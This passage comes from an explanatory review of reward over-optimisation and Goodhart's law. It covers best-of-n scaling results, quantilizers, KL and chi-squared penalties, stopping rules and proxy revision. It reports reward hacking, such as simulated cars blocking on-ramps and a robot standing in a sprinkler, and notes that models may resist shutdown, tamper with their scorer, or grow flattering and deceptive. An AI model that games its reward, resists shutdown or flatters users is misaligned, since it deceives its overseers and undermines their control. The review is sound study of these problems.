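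With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.83 at n = 10 and peaks at 1.00 near n = 150. It then falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000, and returns to zero only at about n = 24 million. The decline is slow because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so each equal increase in divergence multiplies the number of draws required.

Proxies with more parameters did better and had a smaller β. More training data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When the model that wrote the responses had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

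Gao and colleagues also trained models directly with reinforcement learning to get high proxy scores. The gold score again rose and then fell, following R(d) = d(α − β log d), but reaching a similar result took far more KL divergence than with best-of-n. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of over-optimisation, depending on the method. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues didn't work out a formula for how the result depends on the amount of preference data.

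The study's main weakness is its gold model. It probably shared some errors with the proxies, since all were reward models built in the same way, and selection could exploit those errors without lowering the gold score. The experiment also could not detect any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

### Newer measurements

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with small open models. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had written 12,600 responses to each prompt. The proxies had only 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons by a gold model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. On 800 prompts, some proxies produced the familiar rise and fall in gold score as n grew. Others disagreed with the gold model from the start, so any selection gave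 worse responses than the base model did without selection.

They also made a proxy that was exactly right except for the top 5% of responses, where higher scores meant lower true value. From about n = 50, a gentler version of best-of-n that the researchers had tuned got about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. One would expect a gap at roughly this point, because plain best-of-n picks from the faulty 5% about half the time at n = 14 and 92% of the time at n = 50.

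Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall "inevitable", but they prove only that, under certain conditions, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. It could therefore improve steadily. Gui and colleagues give a more careful version, in which the best-of-n curve can't reverse direction more often than true value does as the proxy score rises. If true value never falls as the proxy score rises, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows.

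Huang and colleagues measured correctness instead of agreement with a gold model. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and used each of four reward models, ranging from OASST (1.4 billion parameters) to ARMO-RM (about 8 billion), to select the best of 8,192. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the harder MATH set, among others. The table gives the relative change in accuracy compared with a single response from the same language model, so +100% means twice as many correct answers.

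| Language model and task | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3% | +15% | +42% | +22% |
| Phi-3-Small, MATH | −5% | +5% | +20% | +8% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20% | +47% | +133% | +102% |

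With the three larger reward models, even this much selection improved accuracy in every row, and with LLAMA-RM and ARMO-RM it more than doubled Mistral's accuracy on MATH. With OASST, it lowered accuracy in six of the seven rows. Most of these drops are well outside the margin of error, although the one for Phi-3-Small on MATH is not. On GSM8K, accuracy with OASST rose at first and then fell as n increased. A positive figure in the table doesn't rule out a similar pattern, since accuracy might have been higher at a smaller n.

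The falls in accuracy also imply that at least some of OASST's errors systematically favour wrong answers. If its scores were true value plus an independent error, selection could not have reduced accuracy below the starting level, however heavy the error's tail.

For one GSM8K question, Huang and colleagues plotted ARMO-RM's scores for correct and incorrect answers separately. The two sets of scores overlapped, but the highest score went to a correct answer, so best-of-n would always get that question right with enough draws.

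Gui and colleagues (October 2026) also find that failures are fairly rare with recent models. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and scored the answers with four reward models. As long as the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no combination of problem set and reward model showed a statistically clear decline up to n = 256. In public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task, language model and reward model, the few failures all involved writing code.

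The one clear failure in the maths experiments came when the researchers showed a reward model called Tulu the MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. When they kept the usual format but masked the question, the clear decline disappeared, so the missing information can't be the whole explanation. The unfamiliar format may have caused the decline.

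To detect such failures, they compare the accuracy of the proxy's top few percent of answers with the average accuracy of all the answers. This difference is the accuracy a quantilizer would gain over the base model. For the Tulu reward model, the top 1% of answers were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than average when it saw the questions, and 3.1 points less accurate when it didn't. A top-1% quantilizer using Tulu would thus have helped only when Tulu saw the questions, and would otherwise have been worse than plain imitation.

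### From text to outcomes in the world

These experiments provide evidence about the errors that remain after real training, which the formal models of fragility lack. The errors are more harmful than independent noise but less harmful than the thin spike that Cross and colleagues constructed. In Huang and colleagues' results, strong selection on a weak proxy reduced the number of correct answers by at most about a fifth.

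But this is only weak evidence of how much a powerful agent could lose with the same proxy. All the candidates were texts that an ordinary language model might write anyway, and the worst outcome in the maths tests was a wrong answer, so even a terrible proxy could only reduce accuracy to zero. A plan for running a power grid can do much more harm, which may become apparent only after somebody carries the plan out. Researchers can check 20,000 answers per maths problem against a known solution, but they can't carry out 20,000 power grid plans to see which cause blackouts.

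A good result with one number of draws, n, doesn't guarantee a good result with a much larger one. A flaw in the top 0.01% of the proxy's ranking has little effect until n is in the thousands, so a test with 256 answers per problem would usually miss it. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, results clearly got worse before n reached 512 when the proxy's errors had very heavy tails. When the tail was only slightly heavier than a bell curve's, results were still improving at n = 512, although in theory they must eventually fall back to the base average.

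Averages can hide rare disasters too. Suppose that one response in a million would be catastrophic if somebody acted on it, and that the proxy scores these responses highest. Best-of-8,192 would return one about 0.8% of the time, which would lower measured accuracy by less than one percentage point. If selection also raised accuracy by 20 points, the experiment would count as a success.

None of the tests involved a system trying to mislead the proxy. Gao and colleagues expected their models to be too weak for that, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could do it. A language model whose responses are scored by a reward model also has no opportunity to change the reward model, whereas an agent that acts in the world might be able to tamper with whatever computes its score.

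## What other limits on optimisation have been proposed?

Instead of using a quantilizer, a designer could penalise an agent for departing from normal behaviour, stop its training early, or keep revising the proxy. These methods differ mostly in what the designer has to know.

| Method | What it limits | What the designer must know | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Average departure from a base policy | How strong the penalty should be | Only that some weak pressure on some proxy helps | Little, if the strength is right |
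| Chi-squared penalty | The same, but with more weight on large departures | How well proxy and true reward correlate under the base policy | A lower limit on the change in true reward | Rare but useful behaviour |
| Stopping at a calculated point | How far training goes | How much proxy and true reward could differ | True reward never falls during training | 10% to 44% of the reward, on average, in tests |
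| Stopping when things get worse | How long the agent pursues a proxy | Whether things are getting better or worse | An end to gradual decline | Some harm before anybody notices |
| Setting q from the proxy's error | How much more likely any option can become | The proxy's typical error under the base distribution | A limit on the typical error of the chosen options | Weak selection if the proxy is poor |
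| Revising the proxy | How long any one proxy is in use | Little at first, but a lot of feedback later | Nothing in general | People's time and attention |

### How strong should a KL penalty be?

Marklund and colleagues study an abstract version of the KL penalty used on language models. The system picks a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

$$\lambda \times (\text{average proxy score}) - D(P\,\|\,P_0).$$

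Here P₀ is the base distribution and λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution is the multiplying optimiser from the railway junction example, with λ as its power and each policy's expected proxy score as the rating.

In their version, P₀ is an even draw from the policies that achieve the contemporary value, the best average result possible without information about the world or human values. Their theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is that for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount, and a λ above zero, with which the system beats the contemporary value on average. The only condition is that these policies have some chance of differing in true value.

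The proof constructs such a proxy by shrinking the true reward and adding independent bell-curve noise. The resulting proxy contains almost no information about the true reward, but the noise cancels out on average. Increasing λ slightly from zero therefore shifts probability towards better policies.

A designer can't use the theorem to find the right optimisation pressure, because it doesn't determine how large λ can safely be and it concerns a specially constructed proxy rather than the designer's own. Unlike the noise in the proof, the errors of real reward models sometimes favour wrong answers.

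For example, suppose a base policy picks an ordinary plan worth 0 about 90% of the time and a good plan worth 1 about 10% of the time. Very occasionally, it picks a gaming plan worth −100. The three plans have proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the average true value at different levels of optimisation pressure.

| How often the base policy picks the gaming plan | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 4.5 | λ = 6 |
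|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.09 | −2.86 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00 | −2.79 | −44.5 | −79.6 |

In the first row, the best pressure is about 4.5. If the gaming plan is ten times as common, the same pressure gives a slightly worse result than no optimisation. In the last row, any pressure does harm. The designer can't tell from the proxy scores which row applies. To find out, they would have to measure true value at several pressures, and one of those tests might cause the disaster they wanted to avoid.

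A KL penalty only partly solves the sensitivity problem, because a system can still make one overrated option far more likely, as it does when it exploits heavy-tailed errors. But the same freedom helps when good outcomes are a tiny fraction of the possibilities. In the earlier example, where a good outcome must meet a hundred independent conditions, a system with a perfect proxy and the same 6.6 bits of divergence as a top-1% chooser could reach a good outcome about 7% of the time, compared with about 8 times in 10²⁹ for the top-1% chooser. With a faulty proxy, the system could also reach an equally rare disaster about 7% of the time.

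Kolb (2025), in *Scalable Soft Optimization*, a proposal for a research project, treats the KL penalty as a baseline to improve on. He suggests replacing the total reward r with

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{r-\beta}{\alpha}\right),$$

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. This quantity hardly increases once r is well above the threshold β, so the agent gains little from extreme scores. With the KL penalty still in place, the agent then behaves more and more like a quantilizer as α shrinks towards zero, since it samples from the base behaviour that scores above β. This is exact only if the agent fully controls what happens. In a world with chance events, the agent may take too many risks or too few.

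### Penalising large departures more heavily

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that people choose proxies that normally correlate with what they want. Somebody who wants to shorten commutes might reward high average speed, because the two go together in ordinary traffic. The paper calls a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained for average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

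Their main theorem applies to any policy that never does anything the base policy would never do:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Each Δ is the improvement over the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average factor by which the policy's states and actions have become more likely, minus one. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by two standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the true reward must rise by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. If χ² is 16, the true reward may fall by up to half a standard deviation.

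The theorem also applies to a quantilizer, whose χ² is 1/q − 1. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, choosing from the top 10% is sure to improve on the base distribution when the correlation r is above about 0.81. The same guarantee for the top 1% requires r above about 0.96. These thresholds cover the worst case, and a much lower correlation is enough if the errors are well behaved.

Unlike Goldilocks' Law, the theorem suggests a specific penalty. The designer maximises the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy·√(1 − r²). This requires knowing r, and estimating r from a sample can be misleading. A state that the base policy visits once in a billion steps, with a loss of a million standard deviations, would almost never appear in the sample but would dominate the true correlation. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any policy can make the right-hand side positive.

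The next table shows why the choice of divergence matters. Each limit is set at the divergence a top-1% chooser reaches, and the last column gives the highest probability the limit allows for an option with a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution.

| Limit | Level | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 6.64 bits | 38% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 1% |
| Quantilizer's cap on each option | 100 times | 0.01% |

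A chi-squared penalty therefore handles sensitivity better than a KL penalty does, but it makes rare successes harder to reach, which is still a problem if the base policy almost never accomplishes the task.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies would take in a given state. Theirs compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy visits each state and what it does there. In one of their simulations, an agent gives insulin to diabetes patients, and its proxy puts too much weight on saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time than the base policy takes similar actions, but the patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide a guarantee like the theorem's. For a chatbot that gives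 a single answer, the two comparisons are equivalent.

Computing the divergence between occupancy measures directly is infeasible in a large environment, so the researchers train a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's, and penalise the agent where the network distinguishes them easily.

They tested this in five settings, including traffic and insulin. In the third, an agent set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic using a proxy that ignored political costs. In the fourth, a chatbot learned from a small reward model while a larger one served as the true reward. The fifth was a simple grid world where a robot was supposed to water tomatoes but could stand in a sprinkler and make them all appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

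| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

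Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the base policy every time. In traffic and insulin, the chi-squared penalty produced about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic it produced only 11%. A KL penalty on states alone did better in the pandemic, scoring −10.24. So comparing states helped consistently, but chi-squared did not always beat KL.

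These results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because each is shown at the strength that gave the highest *true* reward, which a designer who needs a proxy couldn't measure. The penalties on states did work over a wider range of strengths, though. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers didn't train the chatbot on it because they found that enough optimisation exploited that model too.

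### Stopping before true reward falls

Training usually raises proxy reward gradually, so a designer could also stop partway. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to work out when to stop. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction through it. If the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically, the angle between their directions is zero. If the angle is 90°, moving in the proxy's direction doesn't change the true reward.

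Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises true reward if the angle between the proxy and true reward is below 90°. When it reaches a face of the solid, it must move along that face, and this new direction may lower true reward. Each further turn takes training further from the proxy's direction, so this risk grows.

Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction could then be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true direction, so it could lower true reward if φ + θ exceeds 90°. The designer should therefore stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight along the proxy's direction. That threshold is about 17% of the straight-line rate for θ = 10° and 50% for θ = 30°.

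The researchers generated 30,400 test cases in small artificial worlds such as grids and trees. In 19.3% of them, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. With the stopping rule, true reward never fell, but the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was more accurate. The rule loses this much reward because it has to prevent a fall under every reward function within the angle θ, even though further training would usually have increased reward under most of them.

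The researchers knew the exact angle because they had generated both rewards. A real designer would have to estimate it, perhaps from expert judgements of true reward. An estimate that is too high only makes training stop sooner, but with one that is too low, the agent may do as badly as it would with no stopping rule.

Early stopping can handle a sharp error in the proxy if the angle is known. Suppose an agent chooses once among a million options whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the proxy is exact except that it gives one worthless option the top score. The angle is then about 0.2°. Applied to this case, the rule stops training while the agent is still choosing from roughly the top 2% of options, and the agent picks the worthless one about once in 11,000 choices, whereas a maximiser would always pick it.

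The rule also doesn't tie the agent to what was common at the start, so an outcome's initial rarity need not be an obstacle. But the angle depends on the proxy's accuracy in every state, including those nobody has seen, so knowing that the proxy works well for ordinary behaviour isn't enough to estimate the angle.

Neth suggests a less demanding strategy, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and optimise it until things start to get worse. Then they stop, look for a better proxy and repeat. They need to know whether true value is rising or falling, but they don't need to measure it.

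Even this can be difficult, because the harm may appear long after the actions that caused it, or things may get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster. People also have to be able to switch the system off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he finds it unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks ensuring that people can switch a system off is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every situation.

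This strategy works best when the decline is gradual, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty. The agent gives up beauty a little at a time, so people could stop the agent after a small loss. At the railway junction, the crash is the first sign of trouble. Stopping when things get worse therefore helps with sensitivity only if the early damage is small and reversible. It does little to address smallness, since it doesn't make good outcomes easier to find.

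### Choosing q from the proxy's error

Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2023 that designers use the proxy's estimated error to set the amount of selection, instead of choosing q by hand. He said soft optimisation makes the "value target" bigger, meaning that an agent that optimises less hard can do well with a wider range of proxies.

The earlier error bound for best-of-n illustrates the idea. For a quantilizer, the bound becomes ε/√q, so a designer who can tolerate a typical error of t should set q to (ε/t)². With ε = 0.01 and t = 0.1, q is 0.01. If better data halves ε, q can fall to 0.0025.

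One commenter in the online discussion said the proposal limits the damage from Goodhart's law but doesn't remove it. The reply was that the agent would still slightly favour overrated options, but that this error should stay constant as the proxy improves and selection gets stronger.

The commenter also worried that developers would always be tempted to allow slightly more optimisation. Each increase would seem to add little risk, and they might not notice they had gone too far until it was too late. The reply was that people have less reason to change q if it comes from a calculation. This probably helps a bit, but developers who want more performance can still decide to tolerate more error.

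The proposal handles sensitivity the same way an ordinary quantilizer does, as long as the error estimate includes rare, extreme mistakes. It doesn't solve the smallness problem. To choose from the top billionth with the same tolerance, the designer would need a typical error of about 0.000003.

### Revising the proxy along the way

Under all these methods, the proxy remains flawed while the agent optimises it. Neth considers whether designers could avoid writing down a proxy by requiring only that an agent's preferences be coherent. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. This doesn't help, because an agent with coherent preferences can still want to kill everyone.

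Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose changing the proxy repeatedly, based on how much true value a little more spending on each attribute would add. At each stage, the proxy covers the attributes with the largest and smallest gains, and the agent holds the others constant, so it moves resources from where they add least to where they add most. In Neth's example, with happiness at 4 and beauty at 2, a little more spending on beauty adds four times as much value as the same spending on happiness. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, repeating such trades leads to the best feasible state.

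Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and they use proxies because they can't do that. Holding an attribute constant is also hard if nobody can measure it.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent keep learning what people want while it works. People could watch and correct it, and it could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn some of their preferences from the environment. Their lower bound on the information a safe proxy needs applies only to a proxy that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment.

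In the paper's toy case, about 9 bits would be enough instead of 9 million once the agent had found out which group of outcomes is attainable. But if people can only answer yes or no to outcomes the agent proposes, and one in a million is safe, they may have to reject hundreds of thousands before they find a safe one. Online learning therefore eases the smallness problem much more if people can point the agent towards good outcomes themselves.

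The sensitivity problem is less severe if people find each error before the agent does much harm with it. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule to decide when to ask for more information, so that the agent refines its proxy once the remaining uncertainty starts to matter. This would be safer than waiting for things to go wrong. But feedback is itself a proxy. Neth points out that language models trained on human feedback can become flattering and deceptive because users like the results.

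A designer can also use several proxies and require the agent to do well on all of them. As with ensembles of reward models, this helps only with errors that the proxies don't share. If three proxies each overrate a different terrible plan, judging every plan by its lowest score rules out all three plans. But if none of the proxies includes beauty because nobody can measure it, the agent will still sacrifice beauty for whatever they do include. Adding proxies also does nothing about smallness, because proxies can only score plans that the agent considers.
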